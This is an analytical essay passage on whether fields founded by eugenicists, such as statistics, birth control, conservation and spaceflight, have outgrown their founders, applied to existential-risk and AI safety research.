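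Bodmer and colleagues, who are trustees of the Fisher Memorial Trust, opposed these removals. They argued that Fisher's eugenic ideas don't outweigh his contributions to science and human welfare, and that he always wanted sterilisation to be voluntary. The first argument seems to answer a different question, because a college can keep teaching Fisher's methods without keeping his window where students eat. The historian Joe Cain, in *What's Wrong With Fisher?*, says they overlooked that honouring Fisher for his mathematics could look like honouring his eugenics. The second argument needs qualifying, because Fisher sat on a government committee that would have allowed a parent or guardian to consent for a patient who couldn't.

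In January 2023 the American Society of Human Genetics published a report on its own history and apologised for some early leaders' part in the eugenics movement and for its failure, at times, to speak out when people misused genetics. Its first president, in 1948, was Hermann Muller, a eugenicist who later signed Russell and Einstein's manifesto. By 2023 geneticists had been working without eugenic aims for decades, so the apology can't have separated their methods from eugenics. It does meet the demand for acknowledgement, and students can now learn about this past from the society instead of from its critics.

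Teachers can do the same. Peter Ralph's *Eugenics and statistics* covers Galton, Pearson and Fisher as part of an advanced course on biological statistics. *The Eugenics History of Statistics* is a chapter in a textbook that also teaches their methods. *How statistical is eugenics?*, based on a talk to genomics researchers, says that the founders of statistics invented many of its basic tools to make eugenic arguments credible, but it doesn't treat the tools as contaminated.

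### Why a ranking of catastrophes is different

Defenders of existential-risk research might argue that it can keep the concept of existential risk and drop whatever came with it from the extropians, just as statisticians kept correlation and dropped eugenics. The comparison is a good one for some of this research. A physicist can check a model of how smoke spreads after a nuclear war without knowing who paid for it, and an engineer can repeat a test of an AI system. But researchers also rank catastrophes to decide which to work on, and nobody can check a ranking in that way.

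Suppose two researchers agree that this century there is a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people and a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that kills everyone. For the first, who counts only the 8 billion people now alive, the pandemic is the bigger problem, with an average of 100 million deaths against 8 million. The second also counts the 10¹⁶ future lives that Bostrom thought possible on Earth, which makes the disaster about 100,000 times worse than the pandemic. Neither has made a mistake, whereas if two statisticians got different correlations from the same heights using the same formula, one of them would have.

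Statistics also involves value judgements. Someone who chooses a threshold for a cancer test must decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one tumour. But she can publish the error rates, and a doctor with different priorities can choose another threshold. Cremer and Kemp's proposal to separate probabilities from values would similarly let researchers show how their ranking of catastrophes changes when future people count for more or less. The probabilities would still be harder to check than error rates, since nobody can rerun the century, so readers would have to rely on the researchers' judgement more than a doctor relies on Fisher's.

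The ranking of people is the part of eugenics that most resembles a ranking of catastrophes. Eugenicists thought they knew which families were superior, but they could not have learned this from any correlation. In 1949 Penrose pointed out to the Eugenics Society that if fitness means surviving and having children, the large, poor families its members worried about were fitter than the members themselves. "The superiority of the infertile intellectuals is illusory," he said. He was joking, but also showing them that their ranking depended on a standard they had chosen.

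Geneticists who followed Penrose stopped ranking families and took up medicine, rather than correcting the ranking with better methods. Medicine also involves value judgments, since people disagree about which conditions are diseases. Existential-risk researchers can't give up ranking as easily, because donors and governments with limited money want to know which danger to deal with first.

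## Birth control, conservation and spaceflight after their founders

Birth control is a cause as well as a body of knowledge, which makes it more like existential-risk research than statistics is. Checking the mathematics is therefore not enough to separate it from its founders. Margaret Sanger led the American campaign for contraception and founded the league that became Planned Parenthood, which now provides contraception and abortion. She also recommended birth control as "the greatest and most truly eugenic method".

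### From Sanger to abortion law

In 2016 Indiana banned doctors from performing an abortion if they knew that the woman wanted it solely because of the fetus's race, sex or disability. Lower courts blocked the ban, and in May 2019 the Supreme Court declined to review the ban because only one court of appeals had considered a law of this kind. In *Box v. Planned Parenthood of Indiana and Kentucky, Inc.*, Justice Clarence Thomas (2019) agreed that the Court should wait, but he wrote a long separate opinion arguing that states have a compelling interest in preventing abortion from becoming "a tool of modern-day eugenics".

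Thomas wrote that Sanger's campaign laid the foundations for legal abortion. He conceded that she was writing about contraception and regarded abortion with horror. But he thought her eugenic arguments applied even more strongly to abortion, because a woman can use it to avoid having a particular child with unwanted traits. Some later advocates accepted such arguments for abortion, including Alan Guttmacher, a future president of Planned Parenthood, who wrote in 1959 that the law should permit it whenever a baby would probably be "abnormal or malformed". Thomas also reported that about two-thirds of American women who learn that a fetus has Down syndrome have an abortion, as do nearly all such women in Iceland.

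This argument has much the same form as the one about existential risk.

| Step | Thomas on abortion | Gebru and Torres on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Sanger promoted birth control partly as eugenics | Eugenicists developed transhumanism |
| Descent | Her movement prepared the way for legal abortion | Transhumanism led to the rest of the TESCREAL bundle |
| Gap | Sanger opposed abortion | Many people who work on AGI don't hold these ideologies |
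| Present evidence | Abortions after a Down syndrome diagnosis, and racial disparities | The PELTIV score, and approving citations of Charles Murray |
| Conclusion | A right to such abortions would put the eugenicists' views into the constitution | The eugenicists' attitudes remain widespread in the effort to build AGI |

Thomas has better evidence of a historical link, since Sanger founded Planned Parenthood herself, while nobody has shown that the founders of extropianism had read Huxley. But his argument also has a larger gap, because Sanger rejected abortion, the practice he wants to trace to her.

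The two arguments usually appeal to different people. Thomas is one of the Court's most conservative members, and opponents of abortion have adopted his historical account. Gebru and Torres write for readers who worry about racism and corporate power, many of whom presumably support abortion rights. Anyone who finds one argument obviously sound and the other obviously unfair should be able to say which step in the reasoning justifies treating them differently.

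### The replies to Thomas

Thomas repeatedly cited a book on eugenics by Adam Cohen, a lawyer and journalist, who replied in the *Atlantic*. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Clarence Thomas, Amateur Historian* (2019) reprinted much of the reply. Cohen wrote that American eugenicists overwhelmingly wanted forced sterilisation, not abortion. He argued that a state that sterilises people is trying to improve the population, while a woman who has an abortion is making a personal decision about one pregnancy.

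This is a good moral distinction, but Cohen went too far when he told Democracy Now! that the eugenics movement "was never about abortion" (*Clarence Thomas Cited This Author's Book to Link Abortion to Eugenics*). Thomas had quoted a 1934 British Eugenics Society statement calling for legal facilities for voluntary abortion. Eugenicists also didn't always insist on force. Thomas quoted an editor of the American Eugenics Society's journal who was pleased that birth control and abortion were achieving eugenic goals without anyone having to mention eugenics.

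Lombardo (2023), in *A Vigorous Campaign against Abortion*, makes the more careful claim that the leaders of the American eugenics movement opposed abortion. Charles Davenport, the most prominent of them, wrote that no eugenicist could support destroying the unfit before or after birth. As late as 1947, the movement's newsletter advertised a Planned Parenthood pamphlet called "Abortion: Crime and Social Failure". Lombardo and Thomas can both be right, since several of Thomas's early examples are British. But Thomas's history is supposed to explain American law, and his best American example, Guttmacher, wrote long after Sanger's campaign began.

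Cohen's distinction also matters for transhumanism. If eugenics requires a government to decide who may reproduce, then parents who choose an embryo for its genes aren't practising it, and Torres is wrong to call chosen enhancement "liberal eugenics". If many private choices can add up to eugenics, Torres may be right, but then Thomas may also be right about Down syndrome. A critic could still treat the cases differently, for example because pregnancy makes demands on a woman's body that choosing an embryo for intelligence doesn't. That argument would be about bodies and consent, and it wouldn't depend on Sanger or Huxley.

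In *Clarence Thomas's Misplaced Anti-Eugenics Concurrence in the Indiana Abortion Case*, the law professor Michael Dorf (2019) called Thomas's argument guilt by association. He wrote that if some people once supported abortion for eugenic reasons, we should reject those reasons but still have to evaluate the "untainted" ones. This seems right, but his other main argument is weaker. He says eugenics can't be an individual project because one woman's decision barely affects the human gene pool, but many such decisions could add up, as votes do in an election. He also gives the example of a baby who would live briefly in pain and then die, although Indiana's law exempted lethal conditions.

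National Review defended Thomas against the charge of guilt by association, arguing that he was showing what leading advocates of abortion really thought. His opinion partly supports this reading, since he calls Sanger's motives "immaterial" to his point that birth control can serve eugenic ends. But if her motives don't matter, his case for Indiana's law has to rest on what happens now. The figures on Down syndrome are relevant to that, regardless of Sanger's role.

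Thomas's figures on race don't bear on Indiana's law. He reports that the ratio of abortions to live births is nearly 3.5 times as high among black women as among white women, "whatever the reasons". A black woman who has an abortion because she can't afford another child isn't rejecting the fetus because of its race, so the law wouldn't apply to her. Earlier in the same opinion, Thomas had complained that the Court still gave legal weight to racial disparities of the kind eugenicists used.

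In *Race-ing Roe* (2021), Melissa Murray argued that Thomas had left out half the history. After the Civil War, American doctors campaigned to make abortion a crime, partly because they feared that immigrants and non-white people would outnumber native-born white Protestants. They also wanted to drive out midwives, many of whom were black or Indigenous. Someone could therefore use Thomas's method to trace abortion *bans* to white supremacy. Lombardo adds the more recent example of a federal judge in Texas who, in 2023, linked abortion to eugenics and relied on the Comstock Act, a nineteenth-century law against sending abortion drugs by post. But the act's namesake, Anthony Comstock, publicly supported eugenic sterilisation.

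Murray also describes Sanger's eugenics as partly a search for allies. Many feminists disliked Sanger's talk of sexual pleasure, and eugenics offered her a successful movement with scientific prestige. This doesn't excuse her, but it affects what her successors could have inherited, because an organisation may be able to do without an argument that its founder adopted to win support. Murray adds that many black women wanted contraception for their own reasons, and that the black sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois supported it, while the black nationalist Marcus Garvey condemned it as "race suicide".

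Murray worried mainly about the law, where origins can matter more than in science. The Supreme Court needs a special justification for overruling its own decisions, and in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) it overruled a 1972 decision partly because that decision had ignored the racist origins of a rule about juries. She thought Thomas was preparing a similar case against *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that protected abortion. The Court did overturn *Roe* in 2022, but mainly because it found no right to abortion in the constitution or the country's traditions, and it put the eugenics argument in a footnote. *Ramos* still shows that an origin can be relevant when a court has a rule requiring it to consider why legislators passed a law. A scientist estimating the danger of a virus has no such rule.

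### Taking down Sanger's name

In July 2020 Planned Parenthood of Greater New York (2020) said it would take Sanger's name off its Manhattan clinic because of her "harmful connections to the eugenics movement". After consulting more than 300 people, it also promised to change how it treated staff and patients of colour. The next year the national organisation's president, Alexis McGill Johnson, wrote in the *New York Times* that the organisation would stop making excuses for Sanger. The Daily Beast's *Planned Parenthood CEO Alexis Johnson Calls Out Founder Margaret Sanger's Racist Past* reported that the organisation had also renamed an award.

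Commentators on both sides of the abortion debate criticised Planned Parenthood's removal of Sanger's name. The Nation's *Canceling Margaret Sanger Only Helps Abortion Opponents* cited her biographer Ellen Chesler to argue that Sanger wasn't a racist, and noted that Martin Luther King had accepted the Margaret Sanger Award in 1966. The Heritage Foundation's *Even With Removing Margaret Sanger’s Name, Planned Parenthood Is Still Influenced by Racist Founder* called the removal symbolic and argued that Sanger's beliefs still influenced the organisation.

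Heritage is right that a new sign doesn't show what happens inside a clinic, but it should say what evidence would. One could compare the advice clinics give to black and white patients with the same medical history, or ask women who received a prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome whether anyone had pressured them to end the pregnancy. If clinics steered patients by race or disability, a statement would not excuse them. Otherwise, critics would need other evidence that Sanger's eugenics had survived there.

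### Huxley and the World Wildlife Fund

Eugenicists also helped start things that hardly anyone now wants to stop. In response to Thomas, Longreads' *We Still Don't Know How to Navigate the Cultural Legacy of Eugenics* (2019) pointed out that eugenics began many American traditions, not all of which people now consider heinous. Several founders of conservation were eugenicists, including the man who popularised the word "transhumanism", though conservation didn't begin with eugenics.

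After a trip to East Africa in 1960, Julian Huxley wrote newspaper articles warning that its wildlife could soon disappear. A businessman who read them suggested an organisation to raise money, and Huxley put him in touch with the conservationist Max Nicholson. They and others founded the World Wildlife Fund in 1961, when Huxley was president of the Eugenics Society. So the fund's link to a leading eugenicist is more direct and much better documented than the extropians' link to him.

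If descent from Huxley were enough to condemn an organisation, a donation to the World Wildlife Fund, which he helped found, would be more suspect than a donation to AI safety. A critic who wants to condemn transhumanism but not the fund needs another premise. A reasonable one is that both transhumanism and eugenics are about improving people, so Huxley's opinions on human heredity could have affected his ideas about transhumanism. Those opinions are much less relevant to wildlife conservation. This premise also gives no reason to look for eugenic ideas in existential-risk research on asteroids.

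Even this contrast isn't perfect, because Huxley saw both causes as part of one task. He thought humans had become responsible for the future evolution of their own and other species on Earth. But describing the World Wildlife Fund as transhumanism applied to animals wouldn't help a donor learn how the fund spends her money, even if the description may be true of Huxley.

The most serious accusations against the fund concern park guards it supported. In 2019 BuzzFeed News reported that the guards had beaten, raped and killed local people. An independent panel later found that the fund had kept supporting some of these forces after learning of alleged abuses, but found no evidence that its staff had encouraged the abuse. This problem more likely stems from colonial game reserves, which often excluded the people who lived there, than from eugenics, so a critic who looked only for Huxley's worst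 opinions would probably have missed it.

### Madison Grant and the Sierra Club

Madison Grant, a New York lawyer, is a harder case. He helped found the Bronx Zoo and the Save the Redwoods League, and helped rescue the American bison. He also wrote *The Passing of the Great Race* (1916), which claimed that inferior races were overwhelming the "Nordic" one, and he campaigned to keep immigrants out. His biographer, Jonathan Spiro, argues that Grant saw saving the redwoods and saving the Nordics as a single project.

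If so, eugenics was part of Grant's reason for protecting trees. But visitors who love redwoods and biologists who study them can want to protect the trees without sharing that reason. Eugenicists also didn't all want the same things. Lombardo describes a letter to Grant in which the eugenicist Paul Popenoe dismissed Sanger's organisation as a "lunatic fringe". Tracing one movement to Grant and another to Sanger therefore doesn't show that the two inherited the same doctrine.

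The day after the New York clinic's announcement, the Sierra Club, an American conservation group founded in 1892, published a statement about its founders. Its executive director, Michael Brune, wrote that John Muir, the club's first president, had made derogatory remarks about black and Indigenous people, and that two other early leaders, Joseph LeConte and David Starr Jordan, had promoted white supremacy and eugenics. Brune promised to move $5 million towards staff of colour and environmental justice.

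Three of the club's directors, including Aaron Mair, its first black president, disagreed and published a defence of Muir in 2021. They argued that his offensive remarks came mainly from his early writing and that he later came to respect Native Americans and believe in human equality. Both sides could be right about the passages they quoted, since people's opinions change. LeConte and Jordan are much harder to defend, but Muir's friendship with eugenicists isn't evidence that he agreed with them.

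The club's earlier votes on immigration are a better test of it. John Tanton, who chaired its population committee in the early 1970s, went on to found a leading anti-immigration group and took an interest in eugenics. Some members wanted the club to campaign for less immigration, saying that population growth harmed the environment. In 1998 the members voted by about three to two to stay neutral, and in 2004 they heavily defeated board candidates who wanted to reopen the question. People can favour less immigration without sharing Grant's racism, so these votes didn't measure racism directly. But they show that an idea close to one of Grant's causes still had support among members, and that most of them rejected it long before anyone wrote a statement about Muir.

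### What rockets kept

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the basic equation of spaceflight in 1903. According to the equation, the speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its full mass to its empty mass. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second and the rocket has to gain 9, roughly what it takes to reach orbit, the rocket must weigh about 20 times as much full as empty. About 95 percent of its launch weight has to be propellant, so engineers build rockets in stages and drop each stage once it is empty.

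Tsiolkovsky was also a cosmist. He believed that every atom could feel, and that advanced beings should spread through the universe and make it happy, partly by painlessly eliminating imperfect forms of life. He wanted humans to breed selectively towards perfection. These ideas are at least as disturbing as anything in Bostrom's old papers.

Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation follows from the conservation of momentum and doesn't depend on any of his other beliefs. Robert Goddard in the United States and Hermann Oberth in Germany worked it out independently, and William Moore, a British mathematician, had published a version in the 1810s. Engineers have to fill most of a rocket with fuel whether or not they have heard of Tsiolkovsky.

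Wernher von Braun built rockets for Nazi Germany and then for the United States. He joined the Nazi party in 1937 and the SS in 1940, and he led the design of the V-2, the missile Germany fired at London and Antwerp. Prisoners from the Mittelbau-Dora concentration camp built the missiles in underground tunnels. About a third of the camp's 60,000 prisoners died, and historians generally think that more people died making the V-2 than in its attacks. In August 1944 von Braun wrote in a letter that he had gone to Buchenwald to look for skilled prisoners for the factory.

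After the war the US Army brought Wernher von Braun to America with more than a hundred colleagues, and he later directed the NASA centre that developed the Saturn V moon rocket. Arthur Rudolph, who had managed V-2 production in the tunnels, managed the Saturn V programme. Rudolph left the United States in 1984 to avoid a court case over his past.

Von Braun's team brought some of the V-2's engineering with them. The Redstone, the first large missile they built for the Army, burned alcohol and liquid oxygen and steered with graphite vanes in its exhaust, as the V-2 had. A Redstone carried the first American into space in 1961. By then engineers were moving to other fuels and ways of steering to improve performance. The design didn't depend on a theory of race, and the prisoners supplied only labour. How they died is therefore no reason to doubt the design, but it is a strong reason for NASA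 to say plainly whom it employed.

Spaceflight's purposes are more mixed. The 1958 law that created NASA made it US policy to use space for peaceful purposes "for the benefit of all mankind", and most satellites now carry phone calls, photograph the weather or help drivers navigate. But von Braun designed the V-2 to hit distant cities, and the Redstone missile could carry a nuclear warhead. The military purpose lasted because the American and Soviet governments both wanted missiles, though neither adopted Nazi racial doctrine.

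Cosmists wanted to settle space so that humanity could last indefinitely, and Elon Musk gives much the same reason for wanting a city on Mars. He could have found that reason in dozens of science-fiction novels, so the similarity is weak evidence of Tsiolkovsky's influence. It also doesn't suggest that Musk wants to eliminate imperfect life.

### Signs that a field has outgrown its founders

Together with statistics and genetics, these cases suggest six signs to look for. No single sign settles the matter, and the answer for existential-risk research is different on nearly every one.

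| Sign | In the older fields | In existential-risk research | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in charge | Penrose replaced Fisher, but von Braun's team ran the moon rocket | Partly: Bostrom's institute has closed and Bengio came from outside, but Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tallinn are still active | How many staff came through the founders' circle |
| Rival schools | Sierra Club members fought over immigration and Muir | Yes: Cremer, Kemp and Thorstad dispute central assumptions | Whether their allies get jobs and grants as easily |
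| Foundations worked out again | Goddard and Oberth derived the rocket equation | Yes for pandemics and nuclear war, partly for AI | How large the risk from AI looks without the field's own estimates |
| Changed practice | Geneticists stopped ranking families and treated patients | Partly: many lists of risks omit dysgenic pressures, and some definitions cover only extinction | Whether anyone still scores recruits by IQ |
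| Explicit repudiation | Planned Parenthood, the Sierra Club and American geneticists criticised their founders | Partly: effective altruists condemned Bostrom's email, but the field has no joint statement | What most researchers think the field owes |
| Founders' texts in training | Engineers can learn the rocket equation without reading about cosmism | Not yet: student groups read *Superintelligence*, and researchers still cite the papers of 2002 and 2013 | How often teachers assign criticism with them |

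New leadership matters less than who sets an institution's aims. NASA employed many of von Braun's old colleagues for years without adopting Nazi racial policy, because Congress and the president set its aims. For existential-risk research, knowing who sets each institute's aims would help more than knowing how old its director is. A university department with several funders probably has more freedom to drop a founder's idea than a charity that depends on a single funder.

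Rival schools within a movement are a good sign only if they can change what the movement does. Sierra Club members could vote, and the losing side had to accept the result. Researchers who dispute Bostrom's assumptions can publish papers, but nobody has to change a grant or a reading list in response.

Working out a field's foundations again, where possible, is the strongest sign, because it removes the need to trust the founders. People who model nuclear winter can do this much as rocket engineers can, but nobody can yet derive the probability that AI will cause extinction from anything as well established as the conservation of momentum.

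An organisation can fake a repudiation of its founders more easily than a change in practice, but repudiation still has some value. Planned Parenthood, the Sierra Club and several scientific bodies all criticised their founders within a few weeks in the summer of 2020, when protests over the murder of George Floyd had made silence awkward. Public pressure clearly influenced the timing, although the New York clinic had begun its consultation the year before. Existential-risk research has no professional society to speak for the whole field, so the lack of a joint apology is weak evidence that researchers approve of the founders. Individual institutes could still write their own histories. An institute that uses Bostrom's definition, for example, could tell new staff where the definition came from and which parts the institute no longer accepts.

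The last row is probably the easiest to change. A teacher can keep assigning *Superintelligence*, just as a biologist can keep reading Fisher. She could assign Cremer and Kemp in the same week and ask students which of Bostrom's conclusions they would still accept if they didn't care whether anyone became posthuman.
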